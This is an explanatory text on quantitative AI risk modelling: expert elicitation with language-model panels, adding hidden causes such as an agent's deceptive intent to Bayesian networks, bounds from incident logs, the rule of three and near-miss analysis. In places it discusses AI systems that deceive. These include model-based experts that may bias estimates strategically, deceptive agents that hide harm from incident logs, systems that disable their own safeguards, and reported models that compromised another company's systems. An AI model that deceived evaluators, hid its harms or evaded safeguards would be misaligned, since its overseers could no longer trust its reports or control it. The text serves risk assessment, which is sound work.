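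*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that *AutoElicit* dealt with well-defined tasks such as clinical classification, and that variables in AI risk models may be much vaguer. It also summarises two studies from 2025. Selby and colleagues found that language models could produce informative priors, but the models disagreed with one another and were biased towards well-documented subjects. Quarks and colleagues obtained estimates of cybersecurity risk that were consistent with one another and moved in plausible directions, though neither property guarantees accuracy.

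Comparisons with human experts have the same limitation. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts' probabilities for a ransomware model were within 6% of the human ones on average. But with the human estimates, risk rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do, while with the simulated ones, a more capable system was sometimes less risky. A modeller could prevent this by requiring that risk never fall as capability rises.

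Lorenz and Fritz gave panels of five simulated experts the scores of various AI agents on hacking benchmarks and asked them to estimate a score they had withheld. With the two strongest models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for using the average of the other scores.

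The ranges were much worse than the estimates. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so a modeller who calculated an equivalent sample size from them would give the panel too much weight. The task was also easier than most questions about AI harm, because the panels could compare the missing score with similar ones. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the agent with the missing score had beaten every agent the panel was shown.

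Simulated experts based on the same model don't give independent opinions either. When Lorenz and Fritz gave one model different roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, the answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points at first and 0.5 after the panel had exchanged views. Different models playing the same role still differed by 4.4 points after the exchange. It therefore makes more sense to use several models than several roles, and to count a panel based on one model as roughly one expert. If each of five panellists on such a panel puts the harm rate for supervised agents at 0.4%, with an equivalent sample size of 1,000, counting them separately gives an updated rate of 0.20%, and counting them as one gives 0.13%.

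Jackson and colleagues also object that this is circular, because the AI systems giving the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. As these systems become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their answers could become biased, perhaps strategically. A system with deceptive intent would have a reason to say that deceptive intent is rare. Even an honest system may have learned its answer from the same published guesses that human experts rely on, in which case its agreement with those experts adds little evidence.

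Because human experts are scarce, Jackson and colleagues don't think this rules out language models, but they want human oversight and checks against real data. The objection is weaker for a question such as how much companies usually pay in ransom, where records exist and the answer isn't about the model itself. It is strongest for the company's 2% and 0.10, which concern AI systems' own intentions and can't yet be checked.

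## Adding a hidden cause without changing what the data predict

The company's log puts limits on the experts' 2% and 0.10, because the incidents caused by deceptive agents and by other agents must add up to the incidents on record. Constantinou and colleagues turn this requirement into a formula for filling in a probability table that also shows when expert judgements are impossible.

The method is designed for cases where the data are good but misleading because a cause is missing. In US data on fatal car crashes, for example, winter appears to be the safest time to drive. A modeller could add driving conditions and speed as expert variables to explain the pattern. When those variables are unobserved, the model should still predict the recorded risk.

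### Solving for the missing row

Suppose the data give an average outcome rᵢ for each state i of a recorded variable, such as a harm rate for each mode. The modeller adds an expert variable with m states. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability of its state j when the recorded variable is in state i, and let rᵢⱼ be the average outcome for that combination. Summing out the expert variable gives a weighted average, which has to equal the recorded one:

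pᵢ₁rᵢ₁ + pᵢ₂rᵢ₂ + … + pᵢₘrᵢₘ = rᵢ

If experts supply all the probabilities and all but one of the averages, the last average can take only one value:

rᵢₘ = (rᵢ − the sum of pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ over the other states) / pᵢₘ

If they supply every average, the first equation becomes a check on their consistency. If two or more are missing, infinitely many solutions fit.

The investor who put the probability of negative growth at 20% has data showing average yearly returns of 6% for properties, 3% for bonds and 10% for shares. He judges that shares return −15% when the economy shrinks. For the average to stay at 10%, their return when it grows must be (10 − 0.2 × (−15)) / 0.8 = 16.25%. He does the same for properties and bonds, so the return across all investors stays at 6.6%.

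The weights can differ between states of the recorded variable. The investor also considers how much of the tax allowance people claim. He thinks they claim all of it on 60% of share investments but only 30% of property investments. For shares, he thinks there is a 20% probability that people claim nothing and a 20% probability that they claim some, and he expects returns of 5% and 7% in those cases. The return with a full claim is then (10 − 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 × 7) / 0.6, or about 12.7%.

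For the invented company's autonomous agents without deceptive intent, the formula gives a harm rate of (0.005 − 0.02 × 0.10) / 0.98 ≈ 0.00306, the rate used so far.

The formula divides by the probability of the state whose row it fills, so the choice of row affects how much it magnifies errors. Dividing by 0.98 hardly changes an error, but dividing by 0.02 multiplies it by 50. Suppose the experts had instead estimated the rate for honest autonomous agents and couldn't decide between 0.003 and 0.004. The first figure implies a rate of 0.103 for deceptive agents, and the second implies 0.054. It's safer to ask experts about the rarer states and let the formula fill in the most common one.

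A related problem arises when the states are ordered. Suppose 90% of autonomous agents have no deceptive intent, 8% have some and 2% have a lot, and the experts give harm rates of 0.004 and 0.015 for the first two groups. The formula then gives 0.01 for the most deceptive agents, so they appear less dangerous than the middle group. Constantinou and colleagues treat a result like this as a sign that the experts should revise their figures.

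### How much harm a hidden cause can explain

Experts might well expect a deceptive agent to be just as dangerous under supervision. If they use 0.10 for supervised agents too, the formula gives (0.001 − 0.02 × 0.10) / 0.98, or about −0.001, which can't be a probability. The result is negative because the 200 deceptive agents alone would have caused 20 incidents, and the log has only 10.

The general rule is:

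prior × harm rate with the hidden cause ≤ recorded harm rate

With a 2% prior probability of deceptive intent, deceptive agents can cause harm in at most 5% of supervised deployments and 25% of autonomous ones. Dividing the left side of the rule by the right gives the probability of deceptive intent after an incident, so the rule requires that probability to be at most 100%.

| Harm rate for deceptive agents under supervision | Incidents they would cause per 10,000 deployments | Probability of intent after an incident |
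|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.02 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 20 | 200% (impossible) |

So it seems better to ask the experts what share of the recorded incidents involved deceptive intent. If they answer 30%, the harm rate for deceptive supervised agents is 0.30 × 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.015. Any answer from 0 to 100% satisfies the rule.

Experts who want to keep 0.10 under supervision can instead lower the prior on deceptive intent for supervised agents. That prior could be at most 1%, and at 1% every supervised incident would involve deceptive intent. A lower prior is plausible if intent means a goal in a single episode, since an agent may be less likely to form one when someone is watching. The modeller would add an arrow from mode to intent and set a different prior for each mode.

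A modeller who adds several hidden causes has to check them together, not just one at a time, because they explain the same incidents. Suppose other experts add a variable for malicious users, who are behind 5% of autonomous deployments, and attribute 40 of the 50 incidents to them. Deceptive intent already accounts for 20. Each figure is possible alone, but they add up to 60, so at least 10 incidents must involve both causes. If the two causes are unrelated, only 10 deployments have both (2% of 5% of 10,000). All 10 would have to end in harm, and no incident could have a cause other than these two.

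Social scientists meet the same arithmetic in ecological inference, which uses group totals to learn about individuals. If 60% of a county's residents are vaccinated and half are Republicans, the vaccination rate among Republicans could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) calls the underlying equation the accounting identity and traces Duncan and Davis's 1953 bounds to it. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) restates these bounds and shows that they are sharp, meaning that every value inside them fits the data. It also warns that they are often wide.

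An assumption about the direction of an effect can narrow these ranges. Elzayn and colleagues assumed that local conditions reinforce any difference between the parties, for example because Republican counties are less likely to require vaccination. This made the range for the gap in Covid-19 vaccination rates about 67% narrower and ruled out a gap of zero. They supported the assumption with individual records for about a million people. The sample didn't have to be representative because they used it only to check the direction of the effect.

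If the company assumes that deceptive intent never makes an agent safer, the rate for deceptive supervised agents must be between 0.001 and 0.05. The log can't narrow this fiftyfold range. The company also has less to work with than the vaccination researchers, who had figures for the share of Republicans in each county, because its 2% share of deceptive agents is an expert estimate. But it could borrow the idea of using a small, unrepresentative sample to establish the direction of an effect, by closely investigating a few dozen agents.

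### The spread of outcomes

Constantinou and colleagues preserve averages but argue that preserving the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is generally neither possible nor realistic. As evidence, they divide twelve numbers with a variance of 238.55 into two groups of six. The groups have variances of 330.56 and 6.97, and combining these with the distance between the group means gives a variance of 246.79 for the whole set. In a second set of twelve numbers, the variance falls from 18.45 to 17.61.

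But dividing numbers into groups can't change how spread out they are. The difference appears to come from the formula for a sample's variance, which divides by one less than the number of values, so by 11 for the full set and by 5 for each group. If we divide by 12 and 6 instead, the variance is the same before and after the split, at 218.67 in the first set and 16.92 in the second.

This is an example of the law of total variance:

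overall variance = average variance within the states + variance of the states' averages

In the investment example, the investor keeps the recorded variance of 500 for shares in both states of the economy. But the average return is −15 in one state and 16.25 in the other, and this difference adds 0.2 × 25² + 0.8 × 6.25² = 156.25 to the overall variance. The total becomes 656.25, and the standard deviation rises from 22.4 to 25.6 percentage points. The model still predicts the right average return, but it makes very good and very bad years more common than they were in the data.

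Data good enough to pin down the average will usually pin down the variance too. The investor can preserve both by reducing the variance within each state to 343.75. The extra variance of 156.25 can't be justified as an allowance for his own errors, because it depends only on how large an effect he claims, not on how unsure he is.

Since the variance within the states can't fall below zero, the recorded variance also limits the effect an expert can claim. For a state with probability p:

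(state's average − recorded average)² ≤ recorded variance × (1 − p) / p

The table applies this to the investor's judgements about negative growth, where p is 0.2.

| Investment | Recorded average (%) | Recorded variance | His average for negative growth (%) | Variance this adds | Lowest possible average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | 6 | 50 | 1 | 6.25 | −8.1 |
| Bonds | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
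| Shares | 10 | 500 | −15 | 156.25 | −34.7 |

His judgement about bonds is the closest to its limit, although the one about shares looks the most dramatic. The bond judgement would account for 56% of the recorded variance, compared with 31% for shares. Bond returns have varied so little that even a drop of 1.5 points in bad years is a strong claim.

This limit adds nothing for a yes/no outcome such as harm, because a harm rate of r always has the variance r(1 − r). Preserving the rate therefore preserves the variance. The limit becomes useful when the outcome is an amount. Suppose the company's 50 autonomous incidents cost an average of $20,000 each, with a standard deviation of $10,000, and 40% of them involved deceptive intent. The averages alone would allow deceptive incidents to cost $50,000 each, with the others costing nothing. The variance lowers the maximum to about $32,000. (If a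 few rare incidents are extremely expensive, 50 cases give a poor estimate of the variance, and this maximum could be much too low.)

### Scoring how realistic a judgement is

Because preserving the average doesn't test the expert's judgement, Constantinou and colleagues add a separate check. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the distribution of outcomes in each state lies from the overall recorded one:

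KL(P‖Q) = the average of log(P / Q), taken over outcomes distributed according to P

P is the recorded distribution and Q is the distribution in one state. The score is zero when the two are identical. *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs* (Veen, Stoel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two normal distributions with the same spread whose means are half a standard deviation apart, which scores 0.125. A shift of d standard deviations between two such distributions scores d²/2.

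For the investment example, Constantinou and colleagues report scores of 1.3 for negative growth and 9.22 for positive growth. A deliberately exaggerated judgement about negative growth scores 23.58. In a model of football teams, they used a score of 10 as the threshold for experts to reconsider their estimates. They advise asking the same expert again first, then consulting others if the new estimates are no better.

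The first two scores don't follow from the published table. The calculation below combines all three investments and treats each distribution as normal, as the paper does.

| Distribution of returns | Mean (%) | Variance | Recalculated score | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 6.6 | 181.4 | | |
| Negative growth | −3.7 | 230.0 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| Positive growth | 9.2 | 198.8 | 0.02 | 9.22 |

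Dropping the normal approximation doesn't explain the gap, because the exact scores can't exceed 0.54 and 0.03. The order of the published scores is also odd. The economy grows in 80% of years, so the distribution for those years must be close to the overall one, yet its score was the worse of the two and nearly reached the threshold.

A modeller therefore shouldn't reuse the threshold of 10. With the spread unchanged, it corresponds to a shift of about 4.5 standard deviations. For shares, this threshold would allow an average return of −90% whenever the economy shrinks, although the recorded variance rules out anything below −34.7%. Constantinou and colleagues say that the acceptable threshold may depend on the kind of variable and that modellers should agree on it in advance.

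The KL score's threshold of 10 is practically useless for rare harms. The experts' rate of 0.10 for deceptive autonomous agents scores 0.08. A rate of 0.50, twice the maximum consistent with the log, scores only 0.66, and the score doesn't reach 10 until the rate is above 0.9999. It is easier to check whether the prior times the harm rate exceeds the recorded rate, and this check catches impossible judgements that the KL score misses.

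Veen and colleagues use a cut-off with a clearer meaning, the Data Agreement Criterion, which Bousquet proposed in 2008. It applies when there are two estimates of the same quantity, one from an expert and one from data. The analyst divides the KL divergence from the data's estimate to the expert's by the KL divergence from the data's estimate to a nearly uninformative benchmark. A result above 1 means the expert's estimate conflicts with the data more than the benchmark does.

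The expert was 90% sure that supervised agents cause harm in 0.3% to 0.5% of deployments, but the log has 10 incidents in 10,000 deployments, or 0.1%. With a benchmark that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, this opinion scores 3.8, a clear conflict with the log. After the correction for overconfidence, which made the standard deviation 2.4 times as large, it scores 0.6, which is no longer a conflict. But this benchmark includes rates that nobody seriously thinks are possible for supervised agents, such as 50%. If the benchmark covers only rates from 0 to 1%, the corrected opinion scores 2.0 and conflicts with the log again.

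Veen and colleagues warn that the choice of benchmark moves the cut-off in this way, though it doesn't change how experts rank as long as the benchmark is uninformative. The criterion is therefore better for comparing experts than for judging whether one of them passes. It also can't test the experts' figure of 0.10, because the company has no separate data on deceptive agents.

### Preserving the whole distribution

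Inverse marginalisation is Kwisthout's term for the reverse of summing out a variable. It is stricter than the formula above because it preserves the whole distribution over the original variables, including their variances and how they vary together. *Inverse Marginalisation for Safely Expanding Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout and Renooij, 2025) develops a safe version for systems that help doctors make decisions. Hospitals are often reluctant to update a system already in use, especially if it would need to be certified again. If an added variable leaves the distribution over the original ones unchanged, much of the earlier analysis and documentation remains valid.

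In the company's two-variable network, preserving the harm rate in each mode preserves the whole distribution. This stops being true when the hidden variable affects more than one recorded outcome.

Suppose the log also shows that 1% of autonomous deployments triggered a security alert, and the original network treats alerts and harm as independent within each mode. Experts say that deceptive agents trigger alerts 20% of the time. The formula gives a rate of 0.61% for the others, so the overall alert rate stays at 1%, and the harm rate stays at 0.5%. But because deceptive agents are more likely than the others to cause both, the two networks predict different numbers of deployments with both an alert and harm. Per 10,000 deployments, the original network predicts 0.5 (0.005 × 0.01 × 10,000), and the new one predicts about 4.2 ((0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.00306 × 0.0061) × 10,000).

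Adding the variable leaves both averages the same but changes what the model predicts about recorded variables, so the addition is unsafe in Kwisthout and Renooij's sense. Their algorithm flags potentially unsafe updates, though a flag doesn't mean that the new variable is wrong. If the log has four deployments with both an alert and harm, the original network's assumption that the two are unrelated was probably wrong, and the modeller should accept the change. But the modeller then has to validate the network again and can't claim that the expert variable left the earlier results unchanged.

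Ideally, adding a variable changes only the tables of the variables it points to. In Kwisthout's example, blood type affects both whether people donate blood and their risk of blood clots. If the modeller adds the Rhesus factor as a second parent of donation, the table for donation has to change and the table for clots should stay the same. Kwisthout expected such local changes to be sound in general but hadn't proved it as of 2022.

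He also suggested a way to choose among the infinitely many splits that preserve the original distribution. The modeller specifies a target distribution that represents background knowledge, then picks the split closest to it in KL divergence. Without background knowledge, the target gives every state of the new variable equal weight. For deceptive intent, that would make half of all agents deceptive. The experts' opinion therefore still determines most of the answer, though the constraints keep the answer compatible with the data.

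Adding a state to an existing variable may or may not preserve the original distribution. The company could split "autonomous" into agents that work alone and agents that work in teams. Merging the two would restore the original 50%, so this is a case of inverse marginalisation. If the company instead introduces a third mode that it has never used before, the new mode takes a share of deployments from both old ones. Kwisthout describes an electrical input that is high 55% of the time and low 45%. Adding a "floating" state with a probability of 10% changes the other two to 50% and 40%, and no merging of states recovers the original figures.

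### When the recorded rate is uncertain

The main objection to preserving the recorded average is that it may be wrong. The estimated harm rate depends on only 10 incidents, although the company's 10,000 supervised deployments may look like the rich data that Constantinou and colleagues require.

The remedy is to keep a distribution over the true rate instead of a single figure. Suppose that before opening the log, the company's engineers expected a harm rate of 0.1% under supervision, with an equivalent sample size of 1,000. Combining this with the log gives a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.1% and a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 0.056% and 0.154%.

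The modeller can combine this with the experts' judgements by simulation:

1. Draw a possible true rate from the Beta distribution.
2. Draw the share of incidents that involved deceptive intent, and the prior, from the ranges that the experts gave.
3. Calculate the harm rates for deceptive and honest agents from these three numbers.

Repeating this thousands of times gives a range for each row of the table, while the distribution of the overall rate doesn't change. Drawing the harm rate for deceptive agents instead of their share of incidents would produce some impossible combinations. Discarding those would leave mostly the higher overall rates, so the experts' opinion would raise the company's estimate of its own incident rate. This may be appropriate if the experts know something that isn't in the log, but the modeller should choose it deliberately.

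Once the true rate is uncertain, the limit on the experts' claims is no longer sharp. The table shows the probability that each claim is possible, keeping the prior at 2%. The last column assumes that half of all incidents caused by deceptive agents never reach the log.

| Claimed harm rate for deceptive agents under supervision | Log is complete | Log misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
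| 0.05 | 46% | 97% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 46% |

With a complete log, random variation in 10 incidents isn't enough to rescue the rate of 0.10. With half the incidents missing, it becomes quite plausible. Allowing for capture probability, the rule becomes:

prior × harm rate with the hidden cause × capture probability for those incidents ≤ recorded harm rate

Only the capture probability for incidents caused by deceptive agents matters here. If these agents hide three-quarters of their harm, the maximum harm rate under supervision rises from 0.05 to 0.20. With the capture probability of 1.2% from the hypothetical industry dataset, the maximum would be above 1, so the data would not rule out any harm rate. The rule is therefore useful for a company's internal log or a field with mandatory reporting, but rarely for public incident datasets.

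Uncertainty about the prior can matter more than the small number of incidents. If the experts think that between 0.5% and 5% of supervised agents have deceptive intent, the maximum harm rate runs from 0.20 down to 0.02, a tenfold range, while the 90% range for the recorded rate is less than threefold. The company would learn more from finding out how common deceptive intent is than from logging a few thousand more supervised deployments.

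Modellers can treat each variable in a network differently. *Predicting the causative pathogen among children with pneumonia* took tables directly from the data wherever there were enough cases, and used experts for the rest. A company with hundreds of recorded minor incidents might similarly preserve their rate while letting experts influence the rate of serious ones. Constantinou and colleagues note that their method is useful for any model with at least one variable whose recorded average is worth preserving.

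### When the formula does not apply

If the expert variable has no arrows leading out of it, there is nothing to solve. For example, the company could add "the incident reaches the press" as a child of harm, and the harm rates would stay the same whatever probabilities the experts chose.

The formula also gives the wrong answer if the recorded cases all come from one state of the new variable, because the recorded rate then applies only to that state. This happens, for example, when the new variable is an event that has never occurred. *Maintenance in Probabilistic Knowledge-Based Systems* (2013) points out that modellers can then keep the old table for that state and only need new probabilities for the others. The company can't do this when the new variable is deceptive intent, because some of the agents in its log may already have had it.

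The difficulty is more serious when the new variable sits between two recorded ones. Suppose the experts decide that autonomy causes harm only by giving agents a reason to deceive. They replace the arrow from mode to harm with one from mode to intent and another from intent to harm. Constantinou and colleagues say that their method isn't meant for this case, because the change alters the structure that came from the data. It still applies to parts of a large network that the change doesn't affect.

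The new structure still has to reproduce the recorded rates. A prior of 2% in both modes can't do this, because supervised and autonomous agents would then cause harm equally often. If 2% of supervised agents have deceptive intent and cause harm at a rate of 0.04, honest agents must cause harm at a rate of about 0.0002. To reach the recorded 0.005, about 12% of autonomous agents would have to be deceptive. The modeller can no longer solve for one mode at a time, because the same two harm rates have to fit both.

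Adding a hidden variable can also change what a model predicts about a new policy, even when its predictions about the records stay the same. Suppose the hidden variable is job difficulty, and 10% of supervised jobs are hard, compared with 90% of autonomous ones. Harm rates of 0.0005 for easy jobs and 0.0055 for hard ones, the same in both modes, reproduce the recorded rates of 0.001 and 0.005. Supervising every agent would prevent no incidents in this model, but it would prevent 40 of the 50 in the original network, read as a causal model.

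## Harms that have never been recorded

Preserving the recorded average makes sense only if the hidden cause was already contributing to it. Some of the causes that worry experts most may never have occurred, such as an AI system that is able and inclined to disable its own safeguards. The modeller must therefore decide whether each hidden state was present in the recorded cases. If it was, the overall expectation should stay as recorded. If it wasn't, the modeller preserves only the expectation given that the state has not occurred, and lets the overall expectation change.

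### Present in the records or absent from them

Constantinou and colleagues illustrate the second case with the same investor, who now fears that Greece will leave the eurozone ("Grexit"). No country had done so, so his recorded average returns all come from years without Grexit. He keeps them as the returns for "no Grexit" and judges that under Grexit they would be −10% for properties, 0% for bonds and −40% for shares. While he doesn't know whether Grexit will happen, the expected return across all investors falls from 6.6% to −0.48%.

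We can recover the probability of Grexit from these figures. Half of the investments are in properties, and the average of 6.6% then requires 20% in bonds and 30% in shares. With those weights, the average return after Grexit is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × (−40) = −17%. If p is the probability of Grexit:

6.6 × (1 − p) − 17 × p = −0.48, so p = 0.30

If the probability were 5%, the expected return would be 5.4%, and it would be negative only if the probability were above 28%. So the investor's conclusion depends heavily on a probability he can't estimate from his data on returns.

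If he had used the formula that preserves the overall average, it would have given a return on shares of (10 + 0.3 × 40) / 0.7, or about 31%, in years without Grexit. But shares returned 10% in his recorded years, none of which included Grexit.

The same choice arises for deceptive intent. If 2% of the autonomous agents in the invented company's log had it, the prediction for the next 10,000 deployments stays at 50 incidents. If none did, the recorded rate of 0.005 applies only to honest agents, and the prediction rises to 69 if 2% of future agents have deceptive intent and cause harm at the experts' rate of 0.10. Predicting 69 when the log already includes deceptive agents would count deception twice.

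There are also cases in between, where deceptive intent was rarer in the past than it will be.

| Share of past agents with deceptive intent | Harm rate this implies for honest agents | Predicted incidents per 10,000 if the share is now 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00306 | 50 |
| 1% | 0.00404 | 60 |
| 0 | 0.005 | 69 |

In the bottom row, the log no longer limits the harm rate that experts can claim for deceptive agents. Experts can claim even 0.50, which the log ruled out when deceptive agents were present, and that rate raises the prediction to 149.

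Someone who puts deceptive intent in the bottom row should explain what has changed. If each of the 10,000 past agents had independently had a 2% chance of deceptive intent, the chance that none had it would be practically zero. The bottom row makes more sense if the company is about to switch to a new model and 2% is the probability that this model is disposed to deceive. In that case, 69 is a weighted average of two very different outcomes, 50 incidents and 1,000.

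### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that none of the company's 20,000 deployments has caused a catastrophe, such as shutting down a hospital's computers. The recorded rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave this warning in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting operations without any deaths or complications. They recommended the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is 3 / n.

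The rule sets the upper limit on the true rate p at the value where a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. The chance of n independent cases without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is good for n above 30. For 20,000 deployments, the limit is 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700.

At the upper limit of 0.015%, a million deployments would produce 150 catastrophes. To lower that limit to one in a million, the company would need 3 million deployments without a catastrophe.

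Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise the common misreading that three is also a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in future cases. If the true rate were 0.00015, the next 20,000 deployments would have three catastrophes on average, with about a 35% chance of more than three.

The rule also assumes that the company would have recorded any catastrophe. If it would have missed half, the limit doubles to 0.0003. A hospital shutdown is hard to miss, but less visible events can go unrecorded. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation with weak safeguards, and its models compromised another AI company's systems. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), other developers then quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

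### How much the prior matters

A risk model needs an estimate for its probability table, not just an upper limit. When no events have been recorded, that estimate depends heavily on the prior. Suppose two experts both put the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per deployment, but their opinions have different equivalent sample sizes.

| Equivalent sample size | Imagined catastrophes | Estimate before seeing the log | Estimate after 20,000 clean deployments |
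|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,010,000 |

The final estimates differ by a factor of 67, and the less certain expert's is the lower one. That expert's initial Beta distribution, with 0.01 imagined catastrophes, puts about 92% probability on a rate below one in a million. Its average is as high as 1 in 10,000 only because it gives a small probability to much higher rates, and 20,000 deployments without a catastrophe rule most of those out.

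The Beta distribution may not match what the second expert believes. An expert who says "1 in 10,000, but I could easily be out by a factor of ten or more" might be picturing a bell curve on the logarithm of the rate. If that curve has the same mean and standard deviation as the Beta distribution, the estimate after the clean record is about 1 in 93,000, more than 20 times the estimate from the Beta distribution. For harms that have never happened, the modeller should therefore ask how likely the expert thinks various rates are, such as one in a million and one in a thousand, and choose a distribution that fits the answers.

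Default priors don't avoid the problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares three that statisticians commonly use when they want the prior to have little influence on the result. They give estimates of 1 in 20,000, 1 in 40,000 and exactly zero for the company's log. All three are symmetrical, so they treat a rate above 50% as just as likely as one below 50%, which is absurd for a rare event.

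Winkler and colleagues prefer to use what is known about similar cases. In one of their examples, a chemical given to patients before an X-ray had caused serious reactions in 0.15% of them, and a new chemical had caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new chemical's risk, twelve times the older chemical's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the mean falls to 0.022% and the upper 95% limit to 0.11%. This is a sensible use of a prior, but it depends on the new chemical being similar to the old one, and modellers of AI catastrophes rarely have such a close comparison.

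Using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can also backfire when it is the limit on a false-positive rate, because exaggerating that rate makes an alarm seem less serious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Only 1 in 250,000 babies has the disorder. If her parents had used the rule of three's limit for the false-positive rate, they would have put the probability that she had it at about 2%. With an estimate based on expert opinion and the 13,000 negatives, it was about 5%. A false-positive rate of zero would have made it 100%. Similarly, if a company's alarm for deceptive agents has never gone off, assuming the highest plausible rate of false alarms would lead the company to take the first alarm too lightly.

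### When past deployments stop being relevant

The rule of three treats past and future deployments as draws from the same process, but a company changes that process when it replaces its model or reduces supervision. Weaker agents may have caused no catastrophe because they weren't able to, and supervised agents may have caused none because a person stopped them in time. Either way, the clean record doesn't show that a more capable agent working alone would be safe.

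Matias and Zhang describe how quickly conditions have changed. By early 2026, people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. The lack of such worms before these models became available is weak evidence about the risk since then.

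One remedy is to count only the deployments that resemble the future ones. If the company plans to run all its agents autonomously, it has 10,000 relevant deployments instead of 20,000, and the limit rises to 0.0003. If only 500 of those used the new model, the limit is 0.006.

That may be too strict, because the old model's record probably carries some information about the new one. The modeller can allow for this by assigning a probability of, say, 10% that the record doesn't apply, in which case the estimate returns to the original 1 in 10,000.

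| Equivalent sample size | Estimate if the record applies | Estimate with a 10% chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,010,000 | 1 in 96,000 |

For the second expert, about 96% of the remaining risk now comes from the possibility that the record is irrelevant. The gap between the experts' estimates shrinks from a factor of 67 to less than 4. Once an estimate is very low, logging more clean deployments of the old model hardly changes it. The company would learn more by finding out how the new model differs.

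### Estimating accidents from near misses

Engineers who can't count accidents often count the events that come before them. Carroll (2004), in *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries*, defines an accident precursor as an event that has to happen for a particular kind of accident to occur, but that has not led to one so far. If analysts can estimate the chance that a precursor becomes an accident, they can multiply it by how often precursors happen:

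accident rate = rate of near misses × probability that a near miss becomes an accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. Its analysts draw an event tree, which starts with a disturbance and branches each time a safety system could work or fail. For a real event, they set the probability of failure to 1 for each system that failed and use estimates for the others.

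Cooke, Ross and Stern (2011), in *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, work through a case from the Dresden 1 reactor in Illinois, where a fault would have prevented an automatic shutdown when the water level fell:

1. The fault lasted 360 hours. The kind of disturbance that would have made it dangerous happens 0.56 times a year, so its probability in that time was 0.023.
2. The automatic shutdown would have failed, so this step has a probability of 1.
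3. The core would then be badly damaged if the operators missed the low water level (0.005), or if they noticed it but the emergency cooling failed (0.995 × 0.005).

The result is 0.023 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005) = 0.000229, or about 1 in 4,400. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* now counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

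Adding these probabilities and dividing the total by the years of reactor operation gives an estimated accident rate. Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004) reports that the first study covered about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. The estimated rate was 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years for that period and 0.16 for 1980 and 1981. Sattison attributes the fall to safer plants, but warns against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports because analysts kept changing their models and selection criteria.

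A few events can account for most of the total risk. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors in ten years, two of which account for about 65% of the risk. Had the reporting system missed those two, the estimate would have been about a third as large. The NRC can be fairly confident that it hasn't missed others like them. Sattison explains that the law requires plants to report such events, that inspectors work permanently on site, and that compliance is "virtually absolute".

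The second factor in the multiplication is harder to estimate with this method. Reagan National Airport in Washington had 944,179 commercial flights in and out between October 2021 and December 2024, according to Michigan Public (2025). In that period there were 15,214 close encounters between a helicopter and a commercial aircraft, which FlightGlobal defines as coming within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. None of the encounters ended in a collision, but in January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near the airport, killing 67 people.

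The 85 very close encounters give a good estimate of the first factor, about 1 in 11,000 flights. The second is much less certain. If 1 in 100 such encounters ends in a collision, we would have expected 0.85 collisions in those 39 months. If it is 1 in 1,000, we would have expected 0.085. The accident itself involved an unlucky combination of events. The helicopter was flying above its permitted altitude and, as NTSB (2026) describes, its crew missed part of an instruction to pass behind the jet because someone on board had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds. (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates US transport accidents.)

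The 85 warnings justified a review of the helicopter route even without an exact probability. The NTSB lists the aviation regulator's failure to regularly review routes and available data among the accident's probable causes.

### Near misses involving AI

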